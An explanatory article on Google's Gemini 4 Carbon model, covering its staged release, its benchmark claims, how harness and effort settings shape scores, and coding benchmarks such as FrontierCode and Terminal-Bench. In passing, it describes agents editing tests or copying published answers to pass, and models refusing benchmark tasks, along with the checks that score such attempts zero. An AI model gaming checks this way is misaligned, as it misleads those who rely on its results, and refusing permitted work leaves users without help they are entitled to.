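# Gemini 4 Carbon: performance on coding, agentic and long-horizon tasks

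## What Gemini 4 Carbon is and what Google claimed for it

Gemini 4 Carbon is a large language model made by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google announced it on 28 October 2026 and made it available to the public on 10 November. It accepts text, images, video and speech, and produces text. Google presented it as its strongest model and made particular claims about its ability to do software engineering and to carry out long, multi-step tasks by itself.

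### Terms

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are on average somewhat less than an English word. Companies usually charge by the token. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models from many companies, says Carbon's window is 1 million tokens. On its page for a rival model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the firm equates 1 million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages of 12-point type.

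While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Suppose an online shop is charging some customers sales tax twice, and a programmer gives an agent the complaint and the shop's code. The model requests a search for every place where the code computes tax, and the search returns two files. In one of them, a discount routine adds tax to a price that already includes it, so the model writes a three-line change and runs the shop's tests. One test fails because the change has broken refunds. The model revises the change using the error message, runs the tests again and stops when they all pass. Every file, error message and failed attempt adds tokens that the model may need later, so long tasks fill the context window and cost far more than a single answer.

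The harness is the software that runs those searches and tests and supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory. Google's harness is Antigravity. In the introduction to its interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes Antigravity as the single harness behind Google's search, Gemini app and cloud products. Programmers use it from the command line as Antigravity CLI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has its own harness, Claude Code. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness.

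A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. An effort level is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Carbon's published results are mostly at "high", while Anthropic and OpenAI call their top setting "max". More effort uses more tokens and usually raises the score. When Artificial Analysis moved Gemini 4 Neon, a later Google model, from high to the next level up, "xhigh", the model's overall score rose by about a point, but its score on GDP.pdf, one of the firm's knowledge-work tests, fell from 33.4% to 28.0% (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

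### From Argon to Neon

Google's larger models were behind schedule in the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), and in July Google was already talking about the next generation, Gemini 4. The company called it its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

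The first result was Gemini 4 Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". Google first gave Argon only to approved security specialists in its Fairwind Program (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*), and opened it more widely on 13 October.

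Google also released Carbon in stages. On 28 October it gave the model to selected cyber defenders through Fairwind and promised everyone else access "as soon as possible", once it had collected feedback and adjusted the guardrails. Varun Mohan, who heads Antigravity, said Google staged the release because Carbon can find and patch security flaws. On 10 November, after a thirteen-day wait like Argon's, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers".

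Neon followed on 18 November and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. The other member of the family is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the successor to Google's fast and cheap Flash models. Koumpouras (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Neon* that Google intends Hydrogen for everyday tasks at the highest speed, Neon for deep reasoning at low cost, and Carbon for the largest and most demanding projects.

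### What "based on Gemini 4 Argon" discloses

With each Gemini model, Google publishes a model card, a short document on the model's inputs, known limitations and safety tests. Carbon's card includes the line "based on Gemini 4 Argon", quoted in *Two Hours of Carbon* by paddo (2026), a programmer who tests models on code from a real product.

That line is a routine entry in the "model dependencies" field of Google's model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) names Gemini 3 Pro there, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) names Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) names Gemini 3.7 Flash. The entry establishes that Carbon descends from Argon and probably rules out a model trained from scratch. It doesn't show what Google did in between or how much computing power the change took. Google might have continued training the finished Argon,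 or gone back to the same pre-trained base and trained it differently from there. Franzen notes that Google released no technical report and no parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model, a rough measure of its size) when it announced Carbon.

Google did describe one difference in how Carbon behaves. According to its post of 10 November, as quoted by paddo, Carbon works by "using more tokens than Argon" to explore, reason and "run extended verification loops". Verification here means testing a change, seeing what fails and trying again, as the agent did in the shop example. paddo describes Carbon as Argon with a bigger budget, and in paddo's test Carbon wrote about a third more output than Argon.

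Results from Artificial Analysis suggest that extra tokens don't fully explain Carbon's higher score. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) found that the two models cost almost the same per task across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, though Carbon scored nine points higher. Both models have the same standard price per token, so if extra tokens were the whole explanation, Carbon should have cost more per task.

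Carbon also answers questions of fact more readily than Argon. On AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, Carbon got 58% of the questions right, ten points more than Argon. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. Argon therefore declined to answer about half of all the questions, and Carbon a little over a third. Longer reasoning might explain some of that shift. Further training seems the more natural explanation, but only Google can settle the question.

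### Google's claims

In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, or hours of skilled human work, to finish. Two weeks later, Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) made the slightly more modest claim of "frontier performance" in the same two areas. Google also promised a "significant leap" in coding and cybersecurity, a phrase Dent (2026) quoted in the headline *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*.

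HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。現在は一部のサイバー防御担当者向け* (2026), a Japanese account of the October announcement, lists Google's other claims. Google claimed large gains in coding and agentic tasks, and further improvement in science, building complete websites, and understanding images and other media. It cited a rise of 89 points on WebDev Arena, a ranking of models by the web pages they build, which put Carbon fourth. In cybersecurity, Google claimed that Carbon was well ahead of other models at finding software vulnerabilities, confirming that attackers could exploit them, and repairing them. The announcement came with a table of 17 benchmark results, and Carbon led on 15 of them.

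Google's announcement said of long tasks, "Internally, our teams have seen Carbon run for days." Franzen and HelenTech both report that Google was describing Carbon continuing after failed approaches, tracing subtle bugs through large codebases and into the low-level parts of a system, and writing fixes for them. Mohan added that colleagues had enjoyed using it in Antigravity "to solve their hardest tasks".

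This is thin evidence, because Google did not say how many such runs there were, what share ended in a working fix, or how long a skilled engineer would have needed for the same job. The last omission matters most, since a run can take days because the problem is hard or because the model is slow. The sentence supports only a narrower claim, that Carbon sometimes worked for days without losing track of the task and that Google's engineers thought the result was worth having.

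According to HelenTech, Google said Carbon could follow Argon so quickly because researchers and models now work together to improve the models. The announcement did not quantify the models' contribution.

### Where Google started from

The size of a "leap" depends on the starting point, and Google's in coding was low. In February 2026 Google DeepMind called Gemini 3.1 Pro the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. In a results table Google published in July, it scored 12% on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. A month later Google reported 65.3% on DeepSWE for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from its cheaper line. Even a perfect score for Carbon would add only 34.7 points to that, less than the 53.3 points Google had already gained, so most of the improvement on this benchmark came before Gemini 4.

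Outside testers later saw a similar improvement. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must complete tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 57%, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The firm called agentic work "historically a weaker area for Gemini models" and noted that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months.

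Argon still trailed on Android Bench in October. HelenTech reported that it came sixth, with a pass rate about half that of the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Carbon then took second place among coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis thought the improvement stood out because Google "has historically underperformed in this area".

### First place on the Intelligence Index

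Carbon made headlines in October for a more general result, its first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into a single number. Artificial Analysis had introduced version 5 of the index the day before Carbon's announcement, with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead. Carbon scored 59 points, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Argon at 50.

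Coding accounts for a quarter of the index, as do knowledge work, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Carbon came first on four of the nine evaluations: AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond (difficult academic questions), Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks for an agent in a terminal) and AutomationBench-AA (a knowledge-work test). These four make up 45% of the index, and none is in the coding category. Artificial Analysis said that Carbon did not lead in coding or in knowledge work as a whole.

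A single component of the index could also account for Carbon's lead. Avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the index, and Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, against 50% for Opus 5.5. If the firm scores this component by subtracting the rate from 100, the difference is worth about two points, twice Carbon's margin. The choice of tests can change the gap between models by more than that. Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the version in use at the end of September, but was seven points behind on version 5.

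Carbon soon lost first place to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November and scored 65. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra and so at about 62. A day later Google's Neon came third with 61, one point above Carbon, so Carbon was no longer Google's highest-scoring model on the index.

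| Model | Company | Index v5, 28 October | Index v5, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | not yet released | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | not yet released | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | not yet released | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | 57 |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 each gained a point between the two dates without any new release. A small revision of the index, from version 5.0 to 5.0.1, may explain the gains.

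## Google's October results and how they were measured

Google's case for Carbon rested largely on a table of 17 benchmark results, which it published as an image in Kavukcuoglu's October announcement. By Franzen's count, Carbon scored highest in 15 of the 17 rows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on FrontierSWE 2, a software engineering test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer.

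### What 15 first places are worth

*Gemini 4 Carbon Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the scores for the two rows that Carbon lost. ClawBeat's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)* (2026) gives Carbon's largest leads over the same two rivals. The ClawBeat piece is an AI-written summary of an article in the newsletter The Rundown.

| Kind of task | Test or area | Carbon's margin |
|---|---|---|
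| Long-horizon coding | FrontierSWE 2 | 4.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra (61.2% to 65.5%) |
| Agentic | OSWorld (offline) | 5.7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (81.5% to 87.2%) |
| Agentic | Workflow automation | 11 points ahead |
| Long input | Reasoning over long inputs | 24 points ahead |
| Other | Hacking | 12 points ahead |
| Other | Mathematics | 8 points ahead |

Carbon led on all the remaining rows, of which there are eleven if each line above is a single row of Google's table. Most of those leads were probably under 8 points, since The Rundown had picked out the biggest. The only coding row Carbon lost was FrontierSWE 2, which consists of long engineering projects, so the loss bears directly on Google's claim of state-of-the-art "long horizon capabilities".

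A count of first places gives a lead of half a point the same weight as a lead of 24 points, though small leads can easily be luck. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% to Carbon's 71.9% on a later Google test of 200 visual office tasks. The gap is about three tasks, and Rijo writes that Google treated it as noise in its report.

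A rough calculation supports Google's reading. If the 200 tasks are a sample of all the office tasks Google might have written, a score near 72% has a standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an unlimited number of such tasks) of at most √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 4.5 points, and somewhat less when both attempt the same tasks. The 1.4-point gap is much smaller than that. On a test of similar size, Carbon's 4.3-point loss on FrontierSWE 2 would also be inconclusive, as would many of its narrower wins. Sampling error would not explain the 24-point lead on long inputs.

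The count also depends on what Google chose to put in the table. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit from the AI-written site The Stochastic Parrot, covers the table Google had published for Argon two weeks earlier. It counted 19 rows, with 13 outright first places for Argon and one tie, while the news site Mashable counted 14 top scores out of 18. Google left Claude Sonnet 5.5 off its chart, though the audit found that it was Argon's closest competitor on the Vals Index, an outside ranking, at 1.9 points behind.

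Carbon also had strong competitors beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. On AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work test that Artificial Analysis ran in October, Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat it. By 10 November, when Carbon became publicly available, Franzen (2026) was already describing its October results as "then-industry leading" in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.

### Who ran the tests

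Aleinikov found that Google tested its own models and took most of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards and system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results and risks. For GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long inputs, Google instead computed every model's scores itself.

So a row of the table can set a number that Google measured in October beside one that Anthropic or OpenAI measured earlier, with different software and settings. Google normally records these measurement details on a separate page for each model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index whose latest entry dates from 5 November, lists Argon's card but not Carbon's. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier and cheaper model released in May, shows Google's general practice, though Google may have changed some details for Carbon.

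| Benchmark in the May document | Who produced Gemini's score | Where rivals' scores came from | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Google | Public leaderboard | The benchmark's default harness, Terminus 2, for all models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Google | Rivals' own reports | Gemini in an internal version of Antigravity; average of five runs |
| OSWorld-Verified | Google | Rivals' own reports | Gemini limited to 100 steps; average of five runs |
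| MCP Atlas | Scale AI | Scale AI | One outside leaderboard |
| MRCR v2 (long input) | Google | Google | Full-length version too long for the other models |

Unless otherwise noted, Google used the scores its rivals had reported for their own models, taking those from the highest reasoning setting when available. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think, an earlier model, states the same rule.

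Self-reported scores don't necessarily put rivals at a disadvantage. Anthropic and Google each have an incentive to test their own models under favorable conditions, so a row like SWE-Bench Pro probably shows each company's best effort. A row is more likely to favor Google when Gemini's score comes from Google's own harness and the rival's comes from a leaderboard that uses a general-purpose one. Google avoided that problem on Terminal-Bench in May by using the Terminus 2 harness throughout.

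Outsiders may also have produced some of Carbon's own scores. The Stochastic Parrot found that Google ran Argon's tests on only ten of 19 rows, and Aleinikov counts third-party leaderboards among the cleanest comparisons in Carbon's table.

### Why the setup is part of the score

A benchmark score can depend a lot on things other than the model. Suppose one task is to fix the online shop that charges sales tax twice, and the model passes if all the shop's tests pass at the end.

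The harness determines what the model sees. One harness might return the few lines around each mention of tax, while another returns whole files and fills the context window sooner. A harness can also include an instruction to run every test before finishing, which reveals that the model's change has broken refunds. Without that instruction, the same model might stop after the three-line change and fail.

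Effort affects how far the model looks ahead. At a higher setting, it might think of refunds before it edits anything. Comparing models at their top settings is reasonable, since it shows the best each can do, but the companies' top settings don't correspond to equal amounts of work. When Artificial Analysis tested Argon and GPT-6 Astra at their top settings in September, Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra wrote 27,000.

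The number of attempts can affect a score even more. Google's May document reports "pass@1", the share of tasks that a model completes on a single try, and its rules for single-attempt results exclude majority voting and running several copies of the model in parallel. If a model has a 60% chance of making the repair on any one try, and the tries are independent, it has a 1 − 0.4³ or 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 0.6³ or 22% chance of succeeding all three times. In real results the gap between these two rates is smaller, because a model fails some tasks every time and passes others every time. Google averaged five separate runs for SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the estimate of the single-try rate steadier without raising it.

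An agent can fail a task because it reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens before it finishes. If the shop's agent had run out of steps just after the refund test failed, the benchmark would have recorded a failure, even though one more revision would have fixed the code. Such limits could affect Carbon strongly because it uses extra tokens to check its work. Customers also face limits. When paddo tested Carbon at medium effort, the subscription's usage quota ran out after two hours and four runs stopped in the middle of a fix.

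Google reported 88.2% for Carbon on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, and measured its public security scores without the guardrails that block dangerous requests, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article by an AI-assisted news site. Approved defenders in Google's Fairwind program can still use a version with fewer guardrails. For everyone else, the score is better read as an upper estimate, because the public model may decline some of the same work.

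#### How the setup can change the winner

Together these effects could determine which of two models ranks first. For example, one model might score 70% on a benchmark's standard setup and 95% on a setup its developer has adapted to it, while a rival scores 80% on the standard setup. The rival would lead by ten points if both models used the standard setup, but would trail by 15 if its standard score were compared with the first model's adapted score.

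A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer, which organizes conferences for programmers, described how a developer adapted a benchmark's setup. The speaker's team had tested several models, and the developer of one of them then reran the benchmark on its own model and published a much higher score. The developer had used compaction, a feature of its own service that the original testers had not used for any model. Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's record with a shorter version so that the agent can keep working when its context window would otherwise fill up, which could easily determine whether it succeeds at a long task.

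### Should a developer test in its own harness?

The best argument for letting Google test Carbon in Antigravity is that many customers will use it there. Google offers Carbon in Antigravity to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, and programmers on that plan want to know how well the two work together. A common harness also has biases. If it lacks compaction, it lowers the scores of models whose makers expected compaction to be available. If its tools differ from those a model trained with, the score partly reflects how well the model adjusts to them. On this view, a score from a common harness can understate how well the model works for customers in its maker's own product.

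The argument is weaker for companies that use Google's API to build Carbon into their own software, because they supply their own harness and may not benefit from Antigravity's. It is also weaker when the tested harness isn't the one on sale. In May, Google used an "internal version" of Antigravity for SWE-Bench Pro. Antigravity also changes over time. Franzen reports that in November Google began previewing a feature that lets a team of agents divide up a project and check one another's work. A score from such a team would be weak evidence of what a single Carbon agent can do.

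The main objection to a developer using its own harness is that it makes models harder to compare. If Carbon in Antigravity beats a rival in another harness, the difference could come from the model, the harness, or the weeks engineers spent fitting one to the other. A developer can also keep adjusting its setup until the score looks good, and has little reason to do the same for a competitor.

Both kinds of test are useful if the tester applies the same policy to every model. For choosing a coding product, it is more useful to have an outsider test each model in its maker's harness. The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index works this way and lists the harness and effort level for each result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 at max effort in Claude Code, and Carbon scored 59 at high effort in Antigravity CLI. The index also includes GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which combines models from Anthropic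 and OpenAI. Comparing the models themselves requires one harness for all of them, as on Terminal-Bench in Google's May document. Google's table is hardest to interpret where Google followed neither policy.

### Which rows allow a direct comparison

By that standard, GraphWalks is the cleanest comparison among the results Google measured itself. Google ran every model, and the test requires an answer to a long input, with no chain of actions for a harness to manage, so Google had fewer settings to get wrong. It still had an interest in the outcome, and an independent repeat would be useful. Carbon also had its largest lead on long inputs.

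Rows whose scores all come from the same outside leaderboard are about as good, provided that every model was run with the same harness or each was run with its developer's harness. Some leaderboards accept entries from many harnesses, which is presumably why Google specified Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench in May.

The other rows compare Google's measurement of Carbon with a rival's score from elsewhere. They are good evidence that Carbon is among the leading models, but weak evidence of how large its lead is. Carbon's two losses are slightly more trustworthy than its wins, because Google had no reason to choose conditions that hurt its own model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested their models under equally favorable conditions, so the gaps in those two rows are also approximate.

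Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, also found Carbon ahead in business automation on its own version of AutomationBench, which makes the 11-point lead in Google's table more credible, at least in direction. The two sources disagree on coding. Anthropic placed first in Google's table only for computer use, but Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5.5 above Carbon as a coding agent. Different tasks could explain some of the disagreement. The Artificial Analysis ranking is still the better guide to which coding agent was stronger in October, because one outside firm ran both agents on the same tasks.

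## Coding: bounded tasks in a codebase or a terminal

Carbon's second place among coding agents in October reflects an average over several coding skills. In the example of the online shop that charges sales tax twice, an agent that changes the code until every test passes has shown that it can write working code. The shop's lead programmer might still reject the change because it duplicates a tax formula from another file or rewrites code unrelated to the complaint. The cause may also lie outside the code, for example in a database that stopped sending new tax rates to the web server. To fix that, the agent has to read logs, restart programs and check the result through the terminal, and it may write almost no code.

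Early coding benchmarks mostly measured whether code passed tests, as does paddo's test on production code, in which Carbon had 17 clean runs out of 20, one more than Argon. Passing tests is a fairly low bar. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote changes that human maintainers would not accept. Maintainers decide which changes to accept into an open-source project. FrontierCode tests whether a model's changes would satisfy them. Terminal-Bench tests work on a machine through typed commands.

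### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each one. The original set has 150 tasks, and the 100 hardest form the "Main" set.

The agent receives a copy of the project's code, a short description of the change, and the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it then works alone in a container, an isolated environment on a computer. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. Cognition kept them short because a human contributor also has to read the code to work out much of what a maintainer wants.

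Grading uses hidden tests to check that the change works, and commands to check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model judges whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. If a valid solution differs from the expected one only in details such as function names, another model adapts the tests to fit it.

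The maintainer marks a check as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the change, and as a non-blocker otherwise. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the checks that it passes. Version 1.1 also gives zero to an agent that looks up the answer online, which is often possible because many of the projects have already published their own fix.

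#### A published task

One task that Lu and colleagues published comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and always sends it to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The agent must then use this function for every warning in the project, add or edit tests, and run the project's formatter.

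The warnings are easy to find, but those that run over several lines are harder to handle. Claude Opus 4.8, the leading model on FrontierCode in June, consistently sent the first line of such a warning through `LOG_WARNING` and wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING`. But if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a log file, the first line would go to the file while the rest still appeared on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 failed the task.

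The instructions required the new function for every warning, but a zero may still seem harsh for code that a reviewer could correct in a minute. A useless change would get the same score. However, somebody has to notice the flaw before anybody can fix it, and noticing such flaws takes a lot of reviewers' time when agents submit dozens of changes a day. A FrontierCode score is therefore closer to the share of changes a maintainer could accept as they stand than to the share of the work the model got right.

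Cognition measured 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that the grader accepts) on its benchmark than on SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how the field measures such agents. It keeps the tasks private so they stay out of models' training data, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the grading task by task.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a working computer environment and a goal. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a task as a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment (a self-contained set of files and programs that behaves like a separate machine) and a test script. An early task supplied measurements of a graphene sample and required the agent to fit two peaks in the data. The 89 tasks in version 2.0 come from problems in real workflows, and each has a human-written solution as well as tests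 (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, *Terminal-Bench*, 2026).

Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks from version 3.0, including two that the latest models had solved every time and two that had public solutions. The team also fixed 19 tasks and set a time limit of eight hours per task, so that leading models rarely fail only for lack of time. Most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their limit on output tokens.

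The task `vf2-speedup-networkx`, quoted in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), is a good example of the style. NetworkX is a Python library for graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. The agent must replace the code that decides whether two graphs have the same structure with a version at least 5,000 times as fast. Hidden tests first compare the new version's answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of graph, then time it on pairs of random graphs with 300 points each.

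Both halves of the task have details that are easy to miss. Python treats the number 1 and the value True as equal, so NetworkX stores them as a single point. An agent that moves the work into a faster language and stores the points' names as text would get two points and fail. The speed requirement applies to the geometric mean of the speedups. If the replacement were 1,000 times as fast on one pair and 10,000 times as fast on another, the ordinary average would be 5,500, but the geometric mean would be √(1,000 × 10,000), or about 3,160, which is too low to pass.

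However, the instructions mention both the equality rule and the geometric mean. Cognition chose the example to show that Terminal-Bench specifies nearly everything, so the agent has little to infer about what the user wants. The test script also gives no credit for readable code, so an ugly program can count as a full success, while an elegant one fails if it is only 4,900 times as fast.

Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks and solutions, which makes cheating easier than on FrontierCode. Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a second AI agent checks for this by reading every command behind each passing attempt. The attempt scores zero if the first agent edited the tests or copied the answer from elsewhere. Reading a library's documentation and searching unsuccessfully for the solution are both allowed.

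### Carbon's results in October

Version 2.0 of the Coding Agent Index, in use when Google announced Carbon, is a plain average of three benchmarks: FrontierCode 1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. The last is a set of 124 questions about how a codebase works. The agent has to trace the code and explain what it does, and it gets credit only if its answer satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages ten or eleven items per question. It fails if it changes the project's files.

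Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and averages the results. Attempts that crash, run out of time or end in a safety refusal score zero, but if the model developer's own filter blocked the attempt, Artificial Analysis first retries up to ten times. Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, so strict guardrails can lower a model's score on tasks it is able to complete.

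Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon second on both FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench. The firm's announcement gave no score for the codebase questions, but we can estimate it from Carbon's 59 points on the index, which averages the three scores. Three times 59 is 177, and subtracting the other two scores, 64 and 51, leaves 62, give or take two or three points for rounding.

| Test | Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
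|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 51% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64% | 64.8% on the public leaderboard |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | about 62% (inferred) | about 65% (inferred) |
| Coding Agent Index | 59 | 62 |

The leaderboard figure for Opus comes from *Terminal-Bench 4.0* by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark and gives the figure a margin of 3.1 points for variation between runs. Artificial Analysis may have measured something slightly different, in which case the inferred figure for Opus on codebase questions would also change.

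The table suggests that Opus's advantage came mostly from changes that maintainers would accept. Its three-point lead on the index amounts to nine points across the three tests, five of them from FrontierCode. The two agents were about level in the terminal.

Carbon's second place is less secure on FrontierCode than on Terminal-Bench. On the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%, below Carbon's 64%. But on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition measured GPT-6 Astra at 53.3%, higher than Artificial Analysis's 51% for Carbon. The two testers' results differ somewhat. Cognition gave Opus 54.6%, while Artificial Analysis gave it 56%, and Cognition reports each model at its best effort level. Even allowing for a difference of a couple of points in either direction, GPT-6 Astra could be ahead of Carbon.

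#### Google's own coding figures

Carbon lost only one coding row in Google's October table, but ClawBeat's account of the table has no figures for FrontierCode or Terminal-Bench.

Carbon's result was much weaker on *Android Bench 2.0*, a benchmark from Google's Android team. It passed 23.3% of its attempts and came seventh among 17 models. The benchmark consists of 30 long tasks in Android apps, such as adding video playback to a news app or moving the password manager Bitwarden to a different software library.

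| Model | Pass rate | 95% range | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 40.0% | 24.0–56.0% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 37.3% | 22.0–52.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 29.3% | 15.3–42.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 28.0% | 13.3–42.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 23.3% | 11.3–36.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | 22.7% | 10.7–36.0% | 82.4% |
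| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 21.3% | 10.0–33.3% | 81.8% |

Carbon's low rank deserves some weight because Google ran this test itself. However, the test has only 30 tasks, so the uncertainty is large. With five attempts at each task, Carbon's pass rate comes to 35 successes out of 150 and Argon's to 32, so the test can't show that Carbon is better than Argon. The 17-point gap between Carbon and Sonnet 5.5 is harder to attribute to chance, particularly because both models attempted the same tasks.

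Carbon was, however, second only to Opus 5.5 in the completion column, which measures how close an attempt came to a full solution. It evidently got most of the way through most tasks and then failed on some remaining detail. Sonnet 5.5 had the same problem with one task in a file manager app, where it averaged 95% completion but failed all five attempts. Completion may matter more to a customer who plans to review and finish the agent's work, while the pass rate is more useful to one who wants to hand over a task without checking the result.

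### Newer rivals

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first with 67.2%. Carbon follows with 65.2%, then GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model, with 64.1% at max effort.

These three scores are too close to separate the models. If the firm ran each of the 66 tasks three times, as it does for the Coding Agent Index, the scores correspond to 133, 129 and 127 successes out of 198. Snorkel AI's margins for variation between runs are about three points for most of the leading models, even with more attempts per task. It is fair to conclude that Carbon was still among the best models at terminal work a few weeks after its release, and that OpenAI's newer model had not clearly overtaken it.

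Neither Fable 5.2 nor Opus 5.5 is in the top three. Artificial Analysis had almost certainly tested Fable 5.2, because the model led its Intelligence Index in November, and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 as one of the index's nine parts. Fable 5.2 therefore probably scored 64% or less here. Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, beat Carbon in October, and the choice of harness may explain the reversal.

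### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a harder version of its coding benchmark, on 27 October, the day before Google announced Carbon. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. The tasks come from more projects and now include security patches and performance improvements. They also have 43% more blocking criteria than the tasks in version 1.0.

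Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that the prompt leaves out but that a careful programmer would infer from the code. In the online shop, the complaint might mention only the double tax on discounted orders, while the same faulty calculation also affects gift cards. An agent that fixes the tax only on discounted orders would fail a thoroughness criterion.

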